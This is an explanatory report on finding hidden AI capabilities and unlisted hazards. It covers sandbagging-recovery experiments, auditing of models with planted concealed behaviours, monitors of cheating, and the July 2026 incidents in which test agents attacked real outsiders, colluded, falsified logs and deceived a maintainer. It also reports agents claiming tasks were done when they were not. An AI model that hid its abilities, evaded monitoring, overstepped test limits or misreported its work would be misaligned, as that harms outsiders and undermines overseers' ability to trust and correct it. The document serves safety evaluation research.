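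Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills in language models and tried to recover them by fine-tuning. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one easily distinguished group of problems also restored performance on others. The method worked less well when the demonstrations were often wrong or hard for the model to imitate, and adding more of them didn't help. If the demonstrations were poor, but not too poor, the researchers could still recover most of the skill by rewarding answers they recognised as good. Poor demonstrations are a concern for any capability that exceeds what human experts can demonstrate, since nobody could write good ones.

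*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an adversarial test. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their ability, and another team of three or four people had to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours with access to the models' outputs and internal activity, but without training them, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. Another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, raised this to two, which is still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

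The second team did much better at recovering skills than at detecting concealment. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both underperforming models. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models had not been underperforming, didn't work. Training sometimes raised the ordinary models' scores too, so the team struggled to tell the groups apart. This confusion matters less in a safety assessment than it did in the game, because testers want the highest score whatever the reason for the low one. Taylor and colleagues warn that skills hidden by researchers may be easier to recover than skills a model conceals for reasons of its own. Both underperforming models also came from one original model, and the tests all had clear right answers.

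*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) shows that the best method for eliciting a hidden capability can depend on how it was hidden. The experiment included two versions of one base model, each with its ability suppressed in a different way. On the first, putting five solved examples in the prompt produced 57.8% accuracy, while full fine-tuning averaged 28.2%, with large differences between trials. On the second, the five examples produced 26.8% and fine-tuning 58.4%. A tester who used only one of these methods would have scored one of the models about 30 points lower than the other method did, and in a real evaluation the tester wouldn't know which kind of model they had.

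Together, the experiments make a good case for using several methods, including training on the task itself. They can't provide a correction to add to a real model's score, because the gap varied so much with the task, the demonstrations and how the skill was hidden. They also depend on testers already knowing which skill to look for.

### From "not found" to "not present"

Buhl and colleagues break down their inability argument, that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, into a set of red lines, with evidence that the model doesn't cross each one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* works through the reasoning in detail for cyberattacks. One of its scenarios involves a person without technical expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. In simplified form, the argument runs:

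1. The risk in this scenario is acceptable if the model can't raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher.
2. The model can't do this if its best obtainable score on a set of hacking challenges is below a chosen threshold.
3. The model scored below the threshold in the test.
4. The testers did not under-elicit the model.
5. Therefore the model can't raise the person to that level, and the risk is acceptable.

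Step 4 explains why the testers' failure to find the capability (step 3) is evidence that the model lacks it (step 5). The template puts step 4 in a side-claim, attached where a claim about a test result replaces a claim about what the model can do. Without step 4, step 3 doesn't support step 5, however low the score.

With τ as the threshold, the inference is:

- C(e) < τ (the test result);
- G(e) < τ − C(e) (the claim about elicitation);
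- so C\* = C(e) + G(e) < τ.

If the model succeeds in two of 20 attempts at the hospital test, it scores 10%, against a threshold of 25%. Leaving aside the chance that the low score was bad luck, the developer has to show that better elicitation would add less than 15 points. GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points on a different test from a change of scaffold. That result doesn't show how large the gain would be on the hospital test, but the developer needs a reason to believe it would be less than half as large.

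The template gives two possible reasons for under-elicitation. Testers may not have worked hard enough, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. To argue against the first, the developer can keep records of its elicitation work, have them independently reviewed, follow published guidelines, and monitor public rankings for new techniques. Nearly all of this is evidence about the process. The template also lists the objections that people who discover an improvement may keep it secret and that a government may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. It suggests setting a cautious threshold to allow for such improvements, but the developer needs to estimate the gap to know how cautious to be.

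The template relies mainly on fine-tuning to counter deliberate underperformance. The recovery experiments partly support this approach. Training on the test task itself worked well in Taylor and colleagues' game but poorly on one of the models in the later experiment, and it requires someone who can produce good demonstrations.

The template then assumes, without offering evidence, that these two reasons cover every important source of under-elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fits neither very well. Experienced testers worked on the evaluation, and the model may have been trying hard to get a high score, yet METR couldn't establish how long a task it could complete without cheating. If "insufficient effort by the testers" is broadened to include flaws in the tests, it covers anything that might go wrong, and a developer can't show that it has ruled all of that out.

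Even a sound inability argument can later become wrong, because people keep inventing better scaffolds for models already in use. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish each capability result as a lower bound, together with the test conditions, and keep monitoring wherever they can see how people use the model. When people can download the model, the developer has no control over it after release, so the developer should do the elicitation work beforehand.

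The template applies this reasoning only to conventional cyberattacks, which people understand well enough to build tests for. For novel attacks, the developer would instead watch for signs of them after release, revise the safety case when something new appears, and have an emergency plan for taking the model offline. The template acknowledges that harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

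## Searching for capabilities and behaviour that nobody listed

Elicitation starts from a named skill, so to find a skill or habit that nobody has named, people have to watch what a model does and notice what matters. The EU's code requires some such open-ended testing but leaves the method to the developer. Experts can explore a model by hand, one AI model can question another, people and software can read records of past behaviour, and researchers can examine a model's internal workings.

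### Exploratory testing by experts

Exploratory testing needs a working system, people who know the relevant field, and time. The testers try whatever seems likely to cause trouble, follow up anything that surprises them, and record what happens. They end up with a set of cases, each proving that the system can do a particular thing.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used this method on agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat channel and a memory that lasted between conversations. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and also tried to make them fail, for example by pretending to be an agent's owner.

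The researchers describe 11 cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information, used computing resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent, in a dispute about keeping information confidential, disabled its whole email program because it had no tool for deleting a message, and it didn't properly check that the information was gone. A designer listing the ways an email assistant could fail might have included leaking a message, but probably not disabling its own email to prevent a leak. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine showed otherwise.

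Shapira and colleagues argue that the method suits "unknown unknowns" because a single concrete example is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. Finding nothing in two weeks would have shown much less, because the 20 researchers tried impersonation, manipulation and exhausting the agents' resources, which are natural ideas for people who study AI, and pharmacists, for example, would have tried different things. The method also doesn't measure rates, so nobody can tell from the 11 cases how often an agent would behave this way in ordinary use.

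The setting also gave little chance to observe any behaviour that develops only when an agent works alone for days. The agents often got stuck during setup, their scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, and people initiated most of their actions.

### Automated auditing

In automated auditing, one AI model (the investigator) explores the behaviour of another (the target). The people running the audit choose both models and give the investigator instructions about what situations to create. The investigator writes a message to the target, reads the reply and decides what to try next. A judge model then scores the conversations, and people read the highest-scoring ones.

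Petri is one such tool. It turns short instructions, called seeds, into long conversations with the target model, and scores each conversation for how concerning and how bizarre it is. A developer can run thousands of them in the time a human tester needs for a few.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing by planting behaviours in models and checking whether an investigator could find them, much as other researchers had tested elicitation. The 14 behaviours included flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each one in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

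The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A judge model counted a run as a success if any guess matched. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings at once, and the model under examination continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

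Giving the investigator summaries of Petri's conversations slightly lowered its overall success rate, to 30.9%, but changed what it found. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, and a planted attitude to animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limits here to its default seeds, which cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly opportunities for serious sabotage. The seeds are themselves a list of hazards, written by people with certain dangers in mind.

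Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. The best tool found it in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training. On models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, the advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared. So none of these percentages can be used as the success rate of a real audit.

Real audits are harder in other ways too. The investigator in the experiment was looking for a behaviour that was known to be there, and the judge knew the answer. A developer with ten guesses about a new model would have to check each one, and might find that all ten were wrong. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better, though. The experiment also tested for propensities, not capabilities. A model that can design a toxin but never mentions toxins unprompted would pass such an audit unless the investigator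 happened to ask about them.

### Reading the logs

Testing and real use both produce logs. An agent's logs usually include the user's request, the agent's actions, the results, and often the model's written reasoning. In a log review, people or software search these records for ones that deserve attention. Testers don't have to think of the right question, because users and tasks have already supplied the situations.

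A keyword search is the simplest way to look for a behaviour in a model's logs, but it can miss cases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a hacking test on which a model scored unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that the model had declined to perform key steps, often calling them too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. A search for typical phrases would have caught some of these refusals, but models worded them in many ways, and some contained no obvious keyword. The researchers suggest using a language model to scan the logs in such cases.

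Clustering goes further because nobody has to say in advance what to look for. *TraceDance* (2026) applies it to 20,000 real sessions, half from Claude Code and half from OpenClaw, two programs that let a model work as an agent. A small language model wrote one phrase for each session's subject and another for its type of task. Software converted the phrases into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar phrases, and used them to sort the subjects and the task types into 20 clusters each. A stronger model then named the clusters and checked that they made sense. The wider project turns real sessions into tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent blames its environment for a failure that its own changes caused.

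Clustering shows what a large collection of sessions is mostly about, but it can easily hide something rare. With 20 clusters, the average cluster contains at least 500 sessions, so five alarming ones would be easy to miss in a group named after their subject. When a program had condensed a long session's history, the descriptions covered only the part before the first condensation, so an agent that began to misbehave after that point would have looked normal.

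*Taxi* (2026) groups the individual steps that agents take, which makes smaller irregularities visible. It describes five cases from real use that would have gone unnoticed without clustering. In one, a user told an agent to investigate a single target, and it went on to investigate others. No single run looked like a fault, because the agents adapted and often still completed the task. These are anecdotes from the tool's users, so they show that clustering can find such behaviour but not how much it misses.

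In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a monitor model reads each run from a set of hacking tests and labels actions that break the rules or fall outside the task. AISI checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and treats its counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases. The tested models often didn't mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. A reviewer who reads only a model's explanations would miss much of the cheating, so the monitor also needs to see the model's actions.

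### Looking inside the model

A model may represent something internally that it doesn't put into words, so some researchers hope to find hidden behaviour by examining its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it processes a text. They record the activations on some prompts and use a tool to translate them into something people can read.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model, the oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. On tests designed for auditing, the oracle matched or beat the best specialised methods.

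Sheshadri and colleagues then tried activation oracles and four other internal tools in their audit. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models trained on conversations. One tool that adjusts activations to make a model more honest reduced the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The best prompting tools did better than any of the internal ones.

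One weakness is that inspection still depends on prompts. To use the oracles, Sheshadri and colleagues recorded activations from 50 general prompts about the model. A behaviour that occurs only in a particular situation, such as a conversation about one country's foreign policy, might not show up in those activations.

The translation can also be wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models trained to keep a particular word secret. A general oracle could still recover the word from their activations, so the models concealed it only in what they wrote. But training an oracle further on one of these models can leave it with blind spots for specific concepts, even though the extra training might be expected to help it read the model better.

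In natural language autoencoders, a related tool, one copy of a model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful rebuild shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activation, not that the description is correct. Similarly, a librarian can use a shelf mark to find the right book without learning what the book is about.

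### Recognising a hazard when it appears

Each of these methods can add a hazard to the list only if the behaviour occurs during the search, a person or an automated system examines the record, and that examiner recognises that the behaviour matters. Running more tests helps with the first condition and reading more of the records helps with the second, but neither helps an examiner who doesn't know that the behaviour is dangerous.

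Suppose a patient asks a hospital chatbot whether she can take St John's wort with her blood thinner, and the chatbot says yes. This herbal remedy can make some blood thinners less effective. A pharmacist reading the transcript would see the danger. A judge model instructed to look for deception and sabotage would give the polite, seemingly helpful answer a low score, however many times it read the conversation.

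*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of methods, observes that some behaviours are abnormal only in relation to the task's intent, a specification or a safety requirement. In *Taxi*, for example, an agent investigated extra targets. Each step could have been reasonable in another task, and was a violation only because the user had set a limit. Reviewers could see the problem because someone had written down an intent, which a HAZOP team also needs before it can recognise a deviation.

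Searching for strange behaviour relies less on ideas about harm. Petri's judge scores conversations for bizarreness, and clustering can reveal an odd group of steps before anyone has decided whether it is harmful. But this works only where the harmful behaviour is unusual. If every agent in a collection oversteps in the same way, that behaviour looks normal. Hazards that come from competence, such as an excellent fraudulent email, are also hard to catch this way.

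Measurements of how well a search works have the same limit. Because people had already identified examples of cheating, AISI could estimate how much its monitor missed. It could not make such an estimate for a type of misconduct that neither the people nor the monitor recognised. Using reviewers from different professions makes it less likely that a type of misconduct will go unrecognised. A second judge model may help less if it learned from similar text and received similar instructions.

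### Three incidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that AI agents taking hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations, and all three published accounts of what happened. Nobody had told the agents to attack anything outside the tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acted against outsiders | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Three organisations, from April | Several people and organisations, 25–28 July |
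| How staff noticed | Security alert about OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Review of past runs, begun 23 July | Security alert about data leaving a test system, 28 July |
| Time before staff connected the activity to the agents | 9 days after the attack began | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest cases | 3 days at most |

Testers can miss a hazard because nobody thought of it (an unlisted hazard), because the tests never created the conditions in which it appears (an untested condition), or because nobody examined the records that contained the evidence (an unread log). All three contributed to these incidents, to different degrees.

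### OpenAI: warnings without a category

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 listed both of the relevant risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The tests measured whether models could find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had designed the test environment to prevent uncontrolled access to outside networks.

OpenAI reports that agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating through a message board, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release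 it, so a hazard search done only for release decisions could easily have missed it.

The tests measured whether these models could attack a system, but no separate test measured whether they would attack one that wasn't a target. OpenAI built a test of that tendency after the incident. By its own measurement, the tendency fell more than 100-fold when the models ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. This is reassuring about the product, but it also means that a test under product conditions could have found almost nothing. The attack occurred with reduced safeguards, during long runs on difficult tasks, and OpenAI hadn't tested for this behaviour under those conditions.

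The evidence was in the logs well before the attack. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI connected its agents to the breach. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning, but mainly when its staff were using models to write code, and less in research such as these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents' written reasoning was often explicit, but OpenAI designed the current system knowing what had happened.

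Even so, an unread log explains only part of the failure, because people did see some of the evidence:

- In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the tests, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop them.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and blocked some routes, and testing resumed on 7 July.

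Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI says that the significance of the messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is the recognition problem inside a company. The general risk was listed, but not the form it took here. Staff could classify a network alert or a broken server, but had no established category for separate agents working together without permission.

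Reading all the logs afterwards was difficult too. METR sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. Some relevant activity was missing from their data, and in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, the agents being studied had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the records, but reviewers can't assume that a log is accurate.

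The two investigations also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers to their tests, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how an automated program would score them. Even someone with the full record may be unsure what kind of behaviour it shows, which makes it harder to decide what to look for next time.

### Anthropic: evidence that took a day to find

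Two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its past hacking tests for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six runs and three models, and in each one a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

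Hacking ability was on Anthropic's list, and the company had been testing for it since February 2025. But the testers thought they were running a closed exercise. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that a test range with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. It hadn't tested what its models would do if they came across real systems while believing everything was simulated.

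That condition mattered, and the three models handled it differently. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated events, not a controlled comparison. Testers still have good reason to create the situation deliberately, in an environment that really is closed.

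The main failure here was that the logs went unread, although they were available throughout and the earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic says that nobody was monitoring the logs in real time and that both companies could have reviewed them more thoroughly. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

However, the search was fast largely because Anthropic knew what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure. Internet access from a closed environment is a fairly definite sign that software can search for. The review is good evidence that Anthropic could find a known type of incident in its logs within a day, but much weaker evidence that the other 141,000 runs contain no surprises of a different type.

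### AISI: an old judgement about newer models

AISI's case differs because the internet connection was intentional. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two practice networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

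In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. On 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had none designed to watch the test itself.

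AISI already knew that models break the rules of tests. Its report on cheating describes a model that, given a misconfigured and impossible task, tried to get into AISI's test systems from outside and set off a security alert. Others knew as well. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in the week after OpenAI's disclosure that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. AISI had also considered the risk of giving agents internet access and accepted it for earlier generations of models, but says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

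Access was therefore an untested condition, because AISI allowed it based on a judgement about weaker models. The attempts to deceive strangers are the clearest unlisted hazard in the three incidents. AISI had never seen agents target real people in this way, and says it didn't anticipate the extent or severity of what they did. The log matters less here because it went unread for three days at most, although monitoring built for the test might have stopped the agents sooner.

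One of AISI's agents also left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents used accounts and materials it had left behind. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave, but it did not publish its full account of how its agents had cooperated until August. Developers need such details in time if they are to use each other's experience when searching for hazards.

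### What the tests had in common

In each incident, the agents used the skill that the tests were meant to measure, but the testers had missed a way that skill could lead to harm. Lists of cyber risks usually start with a criminal or a hostile state using a model, and AISI's own risk models start with a threat actor. These incidents involved no threat actor, and the harm came from agents under test, before or outside any public release. Testers can list a capability and measure it carefully without noticing this kind of hazard.

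None of the organisations credits exploratory testing, automated auditing or internal inspection with the discovery. An audit in which one model questions another would have had trouble producing the Hugging Face attack, since METR found that the agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. Exploratory testing came closer, as Shapira and colleagues had seen unsafe practices spread between agents months earlier, but their agents used chat channels the researchers had given them.

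All three incidents also left traces on real networks, which exposed two of them and made the third easy to search for. A model that gives slightly worse advice to one group of patients wouldn't set off a security alert. So these cases can't show how often log review finds hazards in general, since unnoticed hazards don't get incident reports.

Many of the agents were also working on tasks that they couldn't complete as intended. OpenAI's test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target before it turned to real ones. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that there was no solution within the rules, though AISI found that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

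AISI is now adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. This makes the tests safer and their scores easier to interpret, but it also removes impossible requests, which people often make in ordinary use. Testers who want to know how a model responds to them will have to set some impossible tasks on purpose, in an environment with no outside access, and then review what the model did.

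## Estimating how much remains unfound

The reviews that followed the July incidents produced counts as well as accounts of what went wrong. For example, Anthropic's staff found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs. Statisticians have several methods that use such counts to estimate either how often undetected problems will occur or how many there are. All of these methods treat the search as a sample of the conditions the system will meet later.

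### When a search finds nothing

Take an invented example. A hospital tries its chatbot on 3,000 typical questions about prescriptions, and a pharmacist finds no dangerous dose in any answer. If each answer contains a dangerous dose with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is 3,000. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

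(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a hospital tests a chatbot 3,000 times and sees no dangerous doses, the statistical rule of three lets it say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A chatbot at that rate would still give 10,000 dangerous doses in 10 million conversations. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million trials without a dangerous dose. At about $10 each, the average cost of AISI's longest hacking runs, the trials would cost $300 million.

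The rule assumes that the pharmacist recognises every dangerous dose. If she recognises only a fraction d of them, she sees them at a rate of p × d, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d).

If she catches half of the bad answers, 3,000 clean answers show only that the rate is below about 1 in 500. If d is zero, as it might be for a judge model that has no information about St John's wort, clean answers set no limit on the rate, however many there are.

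The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of each of ten questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate questions. Similarly, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board weren't 1,200 separate trials of whether an agent attacks outsiders.

### A billion hours without a failure

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could show about software that must almost never fail. Their best-known example is the requirement that critical aircraft systems suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

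They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the software run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure. An observer would need to have already watched a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, for even odds of another billion.

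A short test can support a strong claim only if the observer already had strong reasons to believe it. In one example, someone wants even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only 1,000 hours. They essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before the test starts, so they need other evidence for it.

Fixing faults as they are found doesn't remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that show up often tend to be found and fixed first, so the ones that remain are rare and each repair helps less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once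 in 5,000 years of running.

Computing has since become much cheaper, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that engineers can now simulate far more testing. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the method for telling good results from bad ones can be trusted. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is practical.

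### Types that appeared only once

Most searches do find something, and the pattern of what they find is informative. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 transcripts of chatbot conversations and sort the problems into types, such as "wrong dose" or "revealed another patient's name". In this invented record, 12 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next transcript contains a new type of problem at about

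f₁/n = 12/10,000 = 0.12%,

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of transcripts. In 10 million similar conversations, about 12,000 would contain a type of problem that the reviewers had never seen.

The formula works because of what would happen if we shuffled the 10,000 transcripts and read them again. The last one would reveal a new problem only if that problem appeared in no other transcript. This is true of 12 of the 10,000 transcripts (assuming no transcript has more than one problem), so the chance that the last one reveals a new problem is 0.12%. The chance for a 10,001st transcript should be about the same, or slightly lower.

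Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many insects in a forest belong to species they haven't collected. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds many generated inputs to another program to try to make it fail. He treated each input as an animal and the path it took through the code as its species. In one experiment, a fuzzer tested software that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared only once, which put the chance that the next input would follow a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, the chance was below 1 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes. A crash would have counted as a new species, so this figure was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

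These figures help a tester decide whether to continue. After 24 hours, for example, the fuzzer needed about 1.3 million more inputs to find one more path. But the figures are estimates, and a small number of transcripts gives a weak guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound by McAllester and Ortiz that holds whatever the true mixture of types. For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 5 percentage points either way, or about 40 times the 0.12% in the example. Actual errors are usually much smaller than a worst-case bound, but a developer who wants a guarantee can't rely on that.

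A developer who recalculates the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks low enough may stop on a day when it is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They explain it with a gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is already below a chosen threshold. While the chance is still above the threshold, the game doesn't favour the gambler, so a large fortune is evidence that the chance has fallen below it.

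The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had sorted the failures into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type was below 10%. That is a lot of sessions for a modest claim, since nearly one session in ten could still bring a new kind of failure. At most 1,033 of the sessions had failed, so many of the types must have been rare.

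The count also depends on how finely people divide the types. A reviewer who files every medication error under one heading will have fewer types that appeared only once, and so a lower estimate, than one who separates errors by drug. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't deal with it. The estimate then at least measures something the developer cares about.

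### How many types remain

Good–Turing estimates how often unseen problems will occur, not how many kinds there are. Anne Chao, a statistician, developed an estimate of the number, which uses the types seen twice (f₂) as well as those seen once:

unseen types ≈ f₁²/(2 × f₂).

If four types in the chatbot record appeared twice, Chao's estimate is 144/8 = 18 unseen types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to machine learning, describes this estimate as a lower bound. It can also be unsteady. In Böhme's fuzzing experiment, his formula put the total number of paths at about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

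When two teams have searched separately, they can compare their lists. Ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch, a method called capture–recapture. If one team finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m hazards are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂/m.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If its 24 hazards are also 60% of all the hazards, the total is 40. Together the teams found 36 different hazards, so about four remain unfound.

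This calculation assumes that a hazard on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's list. But some hazards are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each team finds 90% of the 40 obvious ones and 5% of the 60 obscure ones. On average each team finds 39, and between 32 and 33 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 47. Together the teams have found about 45, so they will conclude that they have missed one or two, when they have missed about 55.

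Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect in software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions will fail on different inputs. In experiments, this has helped much less than it would if failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Two groups of AI researchers, or two similar judge models, are likely to share blind spots in the same way.

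Comparing two teams' lists can also overestimate the total number of hazards. If the teams divide the work, with one taking cyberattacks and the other medical advice, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. The same happens if they describe one hazard differently, for example if one team lists a software bug and the other lists the wrong medicine that the software displays as a result. Still, if two teams covered the same ground, matched their lists carefully and found mostly different hazards, the developer has strong evidence that many remain unfound. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that few remain.

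### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures can also contain more information than the rule of three uses. A model that refuses 1,000 requests for a dangerous recipe may have been close to answering some of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* using a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Testers can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

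Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, −ln Q(n) falls by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to more queries. The forecast below is an invented example with a factor of 1.5.

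| Queries (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |

A developer who had seen no query with more than a 1% chance of getting the harmful answer would expect one query in 100,000 to have at least a 13% chance.

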